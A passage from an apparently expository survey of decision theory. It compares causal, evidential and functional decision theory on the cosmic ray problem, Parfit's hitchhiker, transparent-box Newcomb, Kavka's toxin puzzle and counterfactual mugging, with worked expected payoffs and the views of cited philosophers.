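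The cosmic ray problem, from Yudkowsky and Soares, has a similar structure. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, and if it does, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her and that she would end up $900 poorer, so EDT recommends the $1. CDT and FDT recommend the $100, because neither her act nor the output of her decision procedure changes the chance of a ray.

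EDT gives this advice only to an agent with extreme beliefs about herself. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, she must put the chance that she will deliberately choose the $100 below about nine in a billion. If she is any less certain, taking the $100 is weak evidence of a ray, and EDT recommends taking it. But her extreme belief would be accurate, because an agent who holds it takes the $1 unless a ray intervenes. An agent equally certain of taking the $100 would also be right. The case therefore avoids the main fault of the smoking lesion, where the EDT agent's belief about people like her was false.

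Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen works here if the ray strikes after she has decided, because she can decide to reach for the $100 without that decision being a sign of a ray. If the ray instead disturbs her deliberation, the reply fails, because deciding to reach for the $100 may itself be the sign that the ray has struck.

### The Newcomb gene

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a forum post, describes a common cause that could act on reasoning. A study finds that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that one-boxers lack it. The Predictor reads the agent's DNA instead of modeling her, and puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she lacks the gene. EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both. FDT also seems to recommend taking both, because her genes do not depend on the output of her decision procedure.

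The causal diagram is the same as for the smoking lesion, yet according to the post, most of its readers will probably take one box. The post suggests that people imagine a gene for smoking or chewing gum as producing a craving, which someone who knows the statistics can resist. A gene for two-boxing might instead make the arguments for CDT seem convincing. An agent could then think as hard as she liked and still be under its influence.

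A reply to the post argues that the best policy for updateless agents depends on how the Predictor picked the gene. If it picked a random gene that happens to correlate with two-boxing, these agents can't change the number of full boxes, so they should take the extra $1,000. If it looked for the most common gene among two-boxers, their choices help determine which gene that is. One-boxing is then better because it can keep their genes from being the ones the Predictor looks for.

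EDT's recommendation also depends on what the people in the study knew. If they chose on impulse and had never heard of the gene, their behaviour is poor evidence about someone who has read the study and reasoned about it, so EDT may recommend taking both boxes. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* makes the same exception for Newcomb's Soda, in which a drink gives people an unconscious craving for one flavour of ice cream and also determines whether they win a large prize. The post defends choosing the flavour associated with the prize, except when the agent knows that the soda and ice cream are linked and earlier subjects did not.

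*Did EDT get it right all along?* removes this way out with its Coin Flip Creation problem. The Predictor tossed a coin before creating the agent. On heads, it made her so that she would one-box in this problem, and filled the opaque box. On tails, it made her so that she would two-box, and left the box empty. EDT recommends one-boxing, and the post argues that this is correct both here and in the medical cases. CDT recommends two-boxing, because the coin has already landed.

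FDT is harder to apply. The coin flip involves no model of the agent, which favours taking both boxes. But to create an agent who will one-box, the Predictor may have had to work out what her procedure would return. If so, a procedure that returns "one box" exists only when the coin landed heads, the contents of the box depend on that procedure, and FDT recommends one-boxing. This possibility also weakens the post's argument about medical cases, since a lesion arises without anyone checking what the patient will conclude.

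### Scoring theories across a population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He writes each case as a set of structural equations, in which every variable is a function of its causes and a random term. An agent is one set of values for the random terms, which represent everything the model does not explain, such as her inherited traits and tastes. Two other variables represent the decision theory she follows and her beliefs about the world.

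In this framework, an EDT agent maximises the average utility of people who perform the act, and a CDT agent maximises the average utility if everyone were made to perform it. Sjölander proposes a third rule, *personal decision theory* (PDT), in which the agent maximises the utility that the act would bring to her in particular. He scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if a policy-maker could get the whole population to follow d, for example through education.

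He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. Under these assumptions, CDT never scores below EDT, and no theory scores above PDT. Consider a version of the smoking lesion in which smoking harms some people, so that 60% would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. Each person gets a utility of 1 from the better act and 0 from the other. Under CDT everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. Under PDT each person chooses the act that is better for her, so the average is 1. EDT recommends the same act to everybody, so its average is at most 0.6.

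PDT wins almost by assumption, since a PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what outcome each act would give her. Causal theorists also usually tell an agent to use whatever she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them meant something like PDT. In the standard smoking lesion, where smoking is harmless, CDT and PDT both recommend smoking to anyone who enjoys it.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the Predictor may respond to the agent's theory as well as to her other traits. CDT and PDT recommend two-boxing, and EDT recommends one-boxing if the Predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the population followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher than EDT only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. A Predictor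 that relies on age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whichever theory people followed, so Δ would be zero and people would earn $1,000 more by following CDT. If the Predictor were 99% accurate under either theory, Δ would be 0.98, and EDT would score far higher. People who followed PDT would earn the same as those who followed CDT, assuming the Predictor treats theories with the same recommendation alike.

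By this measure, the Newcomb gene belongs with the smoking lesion. Teaching people EDT would not alter their DNA, so Δ would be zero and two-boxing would pay better. An evidential theorist can reject the measure, however, because it evaluates theories by the effects of an intervention, and she and the causal theorist disagree about whether such effects should guide choice.

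## Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the cases compared so far, FDT has always agreed with either EDT or CDT. It disagrees with both when an agent has already received a benefit only because someone expected her to give something up afterwards. A mild example is borrowing a car from a neighbour who lends it only to people she expects to refill the tank. Parfit (1984) described a harsher example in *Reasons and Persons*.

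Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver, a stranger, a great reward for taking him home, but he can pay only once he is there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger knows this too and leaves him in the desert for the night. Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. The same difficulty arises when someone offers a reward for an intention alone.

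Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes and add numbers. Their agent is dying in the desert and values her life at $1,000,000. The driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is a lie. Assume that the agent cares only about her own life and money, and that paying would bring her no later advantage. Her two policies are worth:

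- paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The policy of paying is better by $979,010, but once the agent is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing.

A CDT agent refuses to pay at that point, because the ride is over and paying cannot affect it. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that she has survived. Paying would have been excellent evidence of survival when she was in the desert, but now it is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. An FDT agent asks what her decision procedure should return for the input "in the city". She pays, because if the procedure returned "refuse", she would probably have died in the desert.

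The entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, points out that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces would be enough. With the figures above, paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 0.50025.

### The same choice with boxes

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use a more precise version, which they credit to Gary Drescher's work of 2006. Both boxes are transparent. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing both boxes full. What she would do on seeing box B empty does not affect the forecast, so even an agent disposed to do the opposite of whatever the Predictor has visibly forecast creates no contradiction. ("Transparent"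 has a second use in this literature, as Greene points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier apply it to people whose intentions others can read.)

The agent has four policies. With a 99% accurate Predictor, they are worth:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
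| Take box B alone | Take box B alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B alone | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Suppose a CDT agent sees the million in box B. She updates on this, so her probability that the box is full becomes 1. She then considers intervening on her act, which leaves the contents unchanged. Taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both.

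An EDT agent starts with the same update. When box B was opaque, she took only that box because her act was evidence about its contents. Now she can see the contents, and the probability of a full box is 1 whichever act she conditions on. The correlation between act and forecast still holds among people in general, but it gives her no further evidence about the box. She calculates the same two figures as the CDT agent and takes both boxes. A good Predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find box B empty, and they average $11,000.

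An FDT agent does not update in this way. When she sees the full box, she is deciding what her procedure outputs on the input "full". If that output is "box B alone", the Predictor has a 99% chance of forecasting it and filling the box, and she expects $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", the Predictor has a 99% chance of leaving the box empty, in which case she never sees a full box and takes the $1,000 instead, and she expects $11,000. She therefore takes only box B and leaves the $1,000. If she were unsure what she would do with an empty box, the first figure could fall by at most $10 and the second by at most $990, so her choice would be the same.

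An FDT agent who sees the million dollars rates taking both boxes mainly by imagining that the money is not there. Critics have built a more extreme case from this, in which the agent can see a bomb in the box that FDT tells her to take. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal complains that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. In ordinary English, if she took both boxes now, she would get $1,001,000. The referee advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop suggesting otherwise and to say openly that an FDT agent supposes that her theory recommends taking both boxes, not that she takes them. Their formula already fits this description, since it sets the output of a procedure and not an act. But someone who accepts the correction can no longer defend one-boxing by saying that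 the agent would be poorer if she took both boxes.

### Why people pay the driver but take both boxes

The two cases match part by part. The last row of the table assumes that an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the forecast | The driver | The Predictor |
| What the forecast is about | Paying on reaching the city | Taking box B alone on seeing it full |
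| The benefit | A ride out of the desert | $1,000,000 in box B |
| The later sacrifice | Paying the driver $1,000 | Leaving $1,000 in box A |
| Payoff with benefit and sacrifice | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff with benefit, no sacrifice | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff with no benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each payoff in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which act or policy has the higher expected utility, so anyone who chooses by expected utility must treat the cases alike.

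According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people think it rational to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, while the most common view of the transparent boxes is that one should take both. They suggest that people focus on death in the desert in the first problem and on the money lying in a box in the second. They also mention that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

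Framing may be part of the explanation, but the two cases also differ morally. The hitchhiker made a promise to her rescuer, whereas the agent facing the boxes has promised nothing, and the story mentions nobody who loses if she takes the $1,000. If the hitchhiker values keeping her word at more than $1,000, paying is the better act even in the city, and EDT and CDT both recommend it. A person who would pay for that reason and also take both boxes is consistent. The case tests the theories only if the hitchhiker is as selfish as Parfit stipulates, which is hard to keep in mind when imagining a human driver. Replacing the driver with a self-driving ambulance that scans people's expressions and belongs to nobody may help. Anyone who would pay a human driver but not the ambulance was responding to the promise or to gratitude, and does not disagree with CDT.

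The referee proposes something similar as a general substitute for FDT. A designer who wants agents to do well among other people can build CDT agents who care what happens to others. Such an agent would pay the driver if she cared enough about him. The referee grants that she would still take both transparent boxes but thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

### Acting as one would have precommitted

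The first of Yudkowsky and Soares's three arguments for leaving the $1,000 is about precommitment. Suppose that, before the Predictor makes its forecast, someone offers the agent a device that will bind her to take only box B if she sees it full. EDT and CDT agents would each pay up to $979,010 for it. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, which saves the price of the device and requires no warning.

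As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, a CDT agent wants a precommitment device only while it can still affect the forecast. If she doesn't get one, she sees no reason to act later as though she had. An EDT agent who hasn't yet looked at the boxes would want the device even after the forecast, because accepting it would be evidence that box B is full. The premise that both agents would precommit therefore holds for the CDT agent only if she learns of the problem while she can still affect the forecast.

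Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if an agent does badly only because she cannot bind herself, her decision theory is not to blame. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this excuse. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and her success in that problem does not improve the theory's advice to an agent who cannot. The excuse would work if no theory could help an agent who cannot bind herself, but some can. Meacham constructs one, *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to find the policy that was best by her initial beliefs and perform the act it assigns to her present situation, which is in effect what she would have bound herself to do.

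Meacham is right that the excuse fails, but turning the idea into a definite rule has proved difficult. Greene reviews three attempts. In 1986 Gauthier proposed carrying out any plan that would have been best to adopt at some earlier time. He did not say which time, which matters because a causal theorist's best plan changes once the Predictor has made its forecast. Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", from 1990, requires the agent to have actually made a resolution, so it doesn't help an agent who first hears of the Predictor when she is standing in front of the boxes.

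Each of the two versions of cohesive decision theory has a different defect. The evidential version recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The causal version requires the agent to estimate the probability that the forecast still lies in the future, using the beliefs it held before it had any evidence about the date. If that probability is below about 0.001, the causal version recommends two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem, even against a nearly perfect Predictor. An agent using FDT doesn't need to know when the Predictor made its forecast, only whether the forecast depends on the output of the agent's procedure. But FDT requires a map of such dependences, and nobody yet knows how to construct one.

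### Paying not to look

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. An EDT agent does expect this, because being able to see into box B lowers her expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the Predictor foresaw that she would wear it. An FDT agent would gain nothing from a blindfold, because she leaves the $1,000 even when she sees that box B is full.

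This counts against EDT but not against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she would pay nothing for it. Greene sharpens the contrast with a principle that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2013. It says that if someone can tell she would prefer the same option whatever she learned, she should choose it now. An EDT agent knows she would want both boxes whether she saw box B full or empty, yet she takes only one when she can't see inside. CDT satisfies the principle. FDT doesn't violate it, because an FDT agent who could see inside would take one box if box B were full and both if it were empty, so she wouldn't prefer the same option whatever she saw.

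An evidential theorist can answer that information is normally harmless because the decision to look is not evidence of what one will find. In this problem it is, because an EDT agent who looks will take both boxes. Her decision to look is therefore strong evidence that box B is empty. This explains why she wants the blindfold, but it will not satisfy anyone who expected a rational person to be able to see the money and still do well.

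### Who ends up rich

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument from utility and say that the other two arguments get their force from it. With transparent boxes, FDT agents average $990,010, while followers of the other two theories average $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that supporters of all three theories would be glad to hear that a daughter they loved followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her.

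Meacham recounts that Gibbard and Harper used this case to discredit the question evidential theorists put to two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" With transparent boxes, EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents, and the agents who get rich are those who leave a visible $1,000 behind. Gibbard and Harper expected readers to find such agents absurd and to stop treating wealth as a sign of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about who gets rich, but conclude that those agents are right to leave the $1,000.

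The causal theorist again compares agents whose boxes have the same contents. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that among agents who see the million, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. Under Drescher's rule, the two do equally well with an empty box, since both take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people who accept this reasoning rarely get to use it, and that in Parfit's problem such agents are usually left to die in the desert.

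Both observations are correct. If half the population would take both boxes on seeing the million and half would leave the $1,000, then 99 of every 100 people who see a full box will leave the $1,000. The hundredth will take both boxes and get $1,000 more than each of the others. The argument from utility convincingly shows that one should hope to be the kind of person who leaves the $1,000. But it gives someone who already sees the million, and who thinks that only the consequences of her act matter, no reason to leave the $1,000.

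Greene treats the dispute as one about what an experimenter should vary. If she varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, taking both boxes always earns an extra $1,000. If she varies the decision theory people adopt, before the Predictor studies them, those who adopt theories that recommend one-boxing get rich. Greene prefers the second experiment as a test of rationality, because it seems odd to regard an agent's rationality as one more obstacle to getting what she wants. But this experiment doesn't support one-boxing if the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, since no theory she adopts could then affect it. FDT still recommends one-boxing in that case, if the forecast came from a model of her reasoning.

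Greene also rejects the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Greene advises causal theorists to simply admit that rational people end up poorer in this case.

### Being disposed to act irrationally

Parfit had already defended a position of this kind. He was examining the theory that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. He calls it "indirectly self-defeating" because a person who never acts against his own interests can do worse than one who sometimes does, as the night in the desert shows. But he denies that the theory fails by its own standard. Under the theory, the stranded driver should make himself trustworthy if he can, since that would be better for him, but paying later is still irrational. Parfit finds no contradiction in this. He gives the example of a man threatened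 by an armed robber who takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats will not work on him. A causal theorist can likewise say that it is better to be someone who would leave the $1,000, even though leaving it is a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible. Parfit compares his theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the doctor's advice was not at fault. The comparison works for an agent who has time to change. But a hitchhiker who first considers this when the car pulls up may be unable to change before the driver asks for her promise, so the advice would not help her.

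Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He held in 1986 that a disposition is rational if no alternative would bring the agent more utility, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational, so paying the driver is rational. He later narrowed this view, allowing an agent to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, since she is alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead. The agent who leaves the $1,000 passes too, since she has $1,000,000 and would otherwise probably have had $1,000. Someone whose threat has failed does not pass if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. The narrower rule gives a selfish person a reason to pay without appealing to impossible suppositions about her own decision procedure. A causal theorist will ask why she should care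 about the comparison, since never having made the promise is no longer one of her options.

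## The toxin puzzle

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's ride depends on what the driver expects her to do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the reward depends on what the agent intends. An eccentric billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that it works. The money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind and keep it.

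The agent would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but she notices that she could take the money and not drink the toxin. If that is still her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. She also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to change her mind has not formed the intention.

Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could sign away everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Without these rules there would be no puzzle, because hiring a hitman would make intending to drink no harder than intending to go to the dentist, and hypnosis would bypass her reason.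 Kavka wanted to know whether a clear-headed person can form an intention only because having it brings a reward.

The puzzle came out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence. A government may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill a great many people and gain nothing, so the government has a strong reason to have the intention and no reason to carry it out. Kavka wrote about this problem in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). A deterrent intention is conditional on an attack, so if it works, nobody has to act on it. The toxin puzzle, which grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge, removes the condition, so the agent still has to decide whether to drink the toxin after her intention has worked.

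### The argument and its critics

The case for thinking that a rational agent can't win the money runs as follows:

1. By the afternoon, the million is either in her account or not, and drinking won't change that.
2. She will therefore have no reason to drink, and the illness will be a good reason not to.
3. A rational agent doesn't do what she has good reason not to do and no reason to do.
4. She knows that she is rational and can follow steps 1 to 3, so at midnight she believes that she won't drink.
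5. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she won't do.
6. She therefore can't intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

Kavka reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, so he can go directly from step 2 to step 6. Just as a reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese gives nobody evidence that it is, he argues, a reward for intending to drink gives nobody a reason to drink. His argument has an advantage over the argument that relies on belief, because an agent who expects a fit of madness to make her drink tomorrow believes that she will drink but hardly intends to.

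Philosophers still disagree about what blocks the intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, argues that the agent can't form it because she foresees no motive to drink when the afternoon comes. On this account, people can intend things they know to be foolish, like smoking one more cigarette, because they have a motive to do them. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, draws the more modest lesson that it is irrational to intend what one knows will be irrational. He uses it against a dogmatist who knows some fact, infers that any future evidence against it must be misleading, and resolves to ignore such evidence. Once the evidence arrived, she might no longer know the fact, and ignoring the evidence would then be irrational.

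In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) rejects step 2, arguing that the agent's reason for forming the intention also gives her a reason to drink. Drinking is part of the best overall course of action she could have chosen, since she can't choose both to intend sincerely and to back out. It also meets his condition that a plan leave her better off than if she had never adopted it, because although she is ill, she has a million dollars. She should therefore drink, and because she knows this at midnight, she can intend to.

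Gauthier answers those who find this crazy with his own version of the precommitment argument. He imagines a device that straps the agent to a couch overnight and releases the toxin into her mouth at the appointed hour. If using the device would be rational, he argues, so is simply making up her mind to drink. A causal theorist will agree that using the device is rational but deny that this makes it rational to decide to drink without it, as with the transparent boxes. Gauthier grants that the opposing view is consistent, but he objects that it leaves a rational agent trying to outwit her own rationality. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

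Gauthier's own theory doesn't completely escape this difficulty. He imagines a farmer who must promise to help a neighbour in return for her help with his harvest. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 6.4, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. If the farmer is unlucky, though, returning the help would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing, and Gauthier's rule then lets him break his promise. The neighbour can foresee this. She would get 10 if he returned the help and nothing if he didn't, for an expected value of 8, but she can get 9 by working alone, so she refuses. Gauthier makes some of these bargains possible by letting the agent judge a general policy of keeping such promises instead of each promise separately. But a policy can't justify a threat that would bring disaster on the person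 who carried it out, so he withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence, and on his final view the toxin puzzle has a different answer from the deterrence problem it came from.

Michael Bratman sides with Kavka about the toxin. Like Gauthier, he holds that an agent can't rationally settle on an intention that she expects she ought to abandon when the time comes. Gauthier concludes that drinking the toxin must be rational, while Bratman concludes that intending to drink it is not. But Bratman also wants to explain why it can be rational to stick to a plan in the face of temptation. His example, in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005), is a diner who resolves to have one glass of wine because she wants to work afterwards, but halfway through dinner would rather have two. She may stick to one because she knows that she would later regret the second glass and would be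 glad to have refused it. The toxin plan fails this test because an agent who leaves the vial alone will have nothing to regret in the evening.

In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) doubts that regret is the right test. He imagines Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and keeps deserting each for the other. Yuri would clearly do better to commit to one of them. But if he has a contented temperament, he won't regret whatever he does, so Bratman's condition gives him no reason to keep the commitment.

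Holton's own view casts doubt on step 3. He thinks it irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should drop it, and then keep it anyway. But he sees nothing irrational in never reconsidering it, even if doing so would change one's mind. For example, a ship's commander knows only that an attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She resolves to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment, so that she can attend to other threats. If she stopped to recalculate, she would find that a single missile was enough, but she is right not to stop. Similarly, someone who had resolved to drink the toxin might drink it without reconsidering whether she should.

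Unlike the commander, who saves time by not thinking again, the agent has the whole afternoon and worked out the answer the day before. Holton's better argument is that people teach children not to reopen the question of what to do once they have made a promise, and in a world full of eccentric billionaires they might teach them to treat a decision to drink a toxin the same way. He allows that human beings as they are may be unable to form the intention, but denies that this would make it irrational. This is a good argument for having the habit. Parfit and Gauthier disagreed, in discussing the hitchhiker, about whether such an argument also justifies the particular act, which here is drinking the toxin.

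### The scanner as a Predictor

To compare the puzzle with the earlier cases, one can replace the scanner with a Predictor that pays the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent will drink once she has the money. Suppose that the Predictor is 99% accurate, that avoiding the illness is worth $1,000 to her, and that she would never drink without having received the money. Her two policies are worth:

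- drinking: 0.99 × $999,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010
- refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

The toxin puzzle has the same payoffs as Parfit's hitchhiker, with $1,000,000 added to each, and each theory recommends the corresponding action for the same reasons. Once the agent has seen the money in her account, CDT and EDT recommend refusing the toxin, and FDT recommends drinking it.

If an EDT agent avoided checking her account, she would drink too. Drinking would then be worth 0.99 × $999,000 + 0.01 × (−$1,000) = $989,000, compared with $10,000 for refusing. Kavka anticipated this reasoning. His agent remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that earlier winners were the people who drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that she is the first to get the offer or, in an alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. If winners drank less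 often, drinking is evidence that she didn't win, and EDT recommends refusing even if she hasn't checked her account. If she is the first, EDT's advice depends on how often she thinks people do what they intended the night before.

The Predictor version keeps the order of events and the conflict between the best policy and the best act. It changes who gets paid, even if both devices are perfect:

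| The agent | With the scanner | With the Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight and later drinks | Wins | Wins |
| Intends at midnight and later changes her mind | Wins | Loses |
| Has no intention at midnight but would drink on impulse | Loses | Wins |
| Has no intention and would not drink | Loses | Loses |

With the scanner, an agent who intends at midnight to drink the toxin but changes her mind at breakfast keeps the million and stays well. A perfect Predictor would have foreseen this and paid her nothing. The causal structure also differs, since with the scanner the midnight intention causes the payment. CDT would therefore value forming the intention at close to a million dollars. But a CDT agent can foresee refusing the toxin, and by step 5 this prevents her from intending to drink it. The Predictor version leaves out that difficulty because the payment depends only on whether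 she will drink, which anyone can do.

FDT's advice in Kavka's case depends on where the intention comes from. If the agent forms it by working out what she will do in the afternoon, her reasoning at midnight is a model of that later choice, and she is in effect her own Predictor. If her procedure returned "refuse" in the afternoon, she would have expected this at midnight and would not have formed the intention, so FDT recommends drinking. But if the intention came from confusion, such as a false belief that the billionaire could take the money back, refusing would not have prevented it, and FDT recommends refusing. In general, let a be the chance of payment if her procedure returns "drink", and b the chance if it returns "refuse". Drinking is the better policy when a × $999,000 exceeds b × $1,000,000, which means b is less than 99.9% of a, so even a loose connection between the afternoon's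 choice and the midnight intention is enough.

The scanner doesn't have to be perfect either. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models it as a lie detector that can make mistakes and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70% to 80%. At 75%, if the reading tracks what the agent will really do, drinking has an expected value of $749,250 and refusing $250,000. Wapner's own model also yields a best course of action, but he judges it irrational and therefore useless to a rational player. A table of expected values can't settle the puzzle if it lists intending to drink among the agent's options, since Kavka denies that she has that option.

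### Offers that come more than once

The contract forbids outside incentives, but the agent might create an internal one. The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests what the psychiatrist George Ainslie called a private side bet, in which the agent stakes something she values, such as her confidence in her own resolutions, on drinking the toxin. Kavka stipulates that she can release herself from promises to herself, so the stake must be something she would actually lose by not drinking. MacIntosh (2022) defends a more drastic remedy, which is to change the agent's aims so that she cares about carrying out the intention. She would then have an ordinary reason to drink, though it is hard to see how she could acquire the new aim by midnight.

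A private side bet makes more sense if the agent expects further offers. Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, a paper on why God might permit evil, considers a long series of them. Each time, a coin toss decides whether the agent faces the toxin or receives the million on condition that she would have drunk it. EDT recommends drinking, because drinking now is evidence that she would drink in later rounds. CDT recommends drinking only if it would affect those rounds. It might do so for an ordinary person, who may find it easier to trust herself after drinking once, but not for a perfectly rational agent, who will decide each time by what she then stands to gain or lose.

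Pittard thinks that she should drink anyway and that CDT is wrong to recommend an act only if it makes a difference. He imagines two perfectly rational people in separate rooms, each with a button that gives a mild shock. If at least one of them presses, both win $1,000,000. It seems obvious that each should press. But if rationality requires pressing, each can be sure that the other will press, so her own press makes no difference to the prize and CDT implies that she shouldn't press. A causal theorist can reply that rationality doesn't require either act here. If the shock is as bad as losing $100, the two are in equilibrium when each presses with a probability of 99.99%. Neither can then be certain that the other will press, and the chance that both fail to press is one in a hundred million.

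Even if Pittard is right about the buttons, his argument gives the agent no reason to drink in a round she knows is the last, as he accepts. If she also knows how many rounds there will be, it gives her no reason to drink in any of them. She can foresee refusing in the last round, so drinking in the one before it can't be a sign that she will drink again, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An FDT agent whose midnight intention depends on her afternoon choice would drink in every round, including the last.

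## Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a forum post, describes an agent who would get nothing for paying, unlike the hitchhiker, who survives, and the agent who drinks the toxin, who has a million dollars. The Predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. The Predictor is honest and never wrong. The agent had not heard of this arrangement before the toss, and she will never meet the Predictor again.

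| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by an expected $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, she is $100 better off refusing. With these prizes, this conflict arises whenever the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot change how the coin landed. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows the coin landed tails, and paying would be evidence only that she is $100 poorer. An FDT agent asks what her procedure should return for the input "asked for $100 after tails". The Predictor's forecast after heads depends on that output, so returning "pay" is worth $4,950 on average and returning "refuse" is worth nothing. She therefore pays, as does an agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT),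 which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

An agent who ranks policies instead of acts will still refuse to pay if she takes it as given that the coin landed tails, because the policy of paying is then worth −$100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that, to act as she would have bound herself to act, an agent must choose among policies and also stop conditioning on her observations. An agent who did both would pay whether she reasoned causally or evidentially, since a policy fixed before the toss would influence the forecast and be evidence about it. The case therefore mainly tests whether an agent should update on what she sees.

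### What the payer gets

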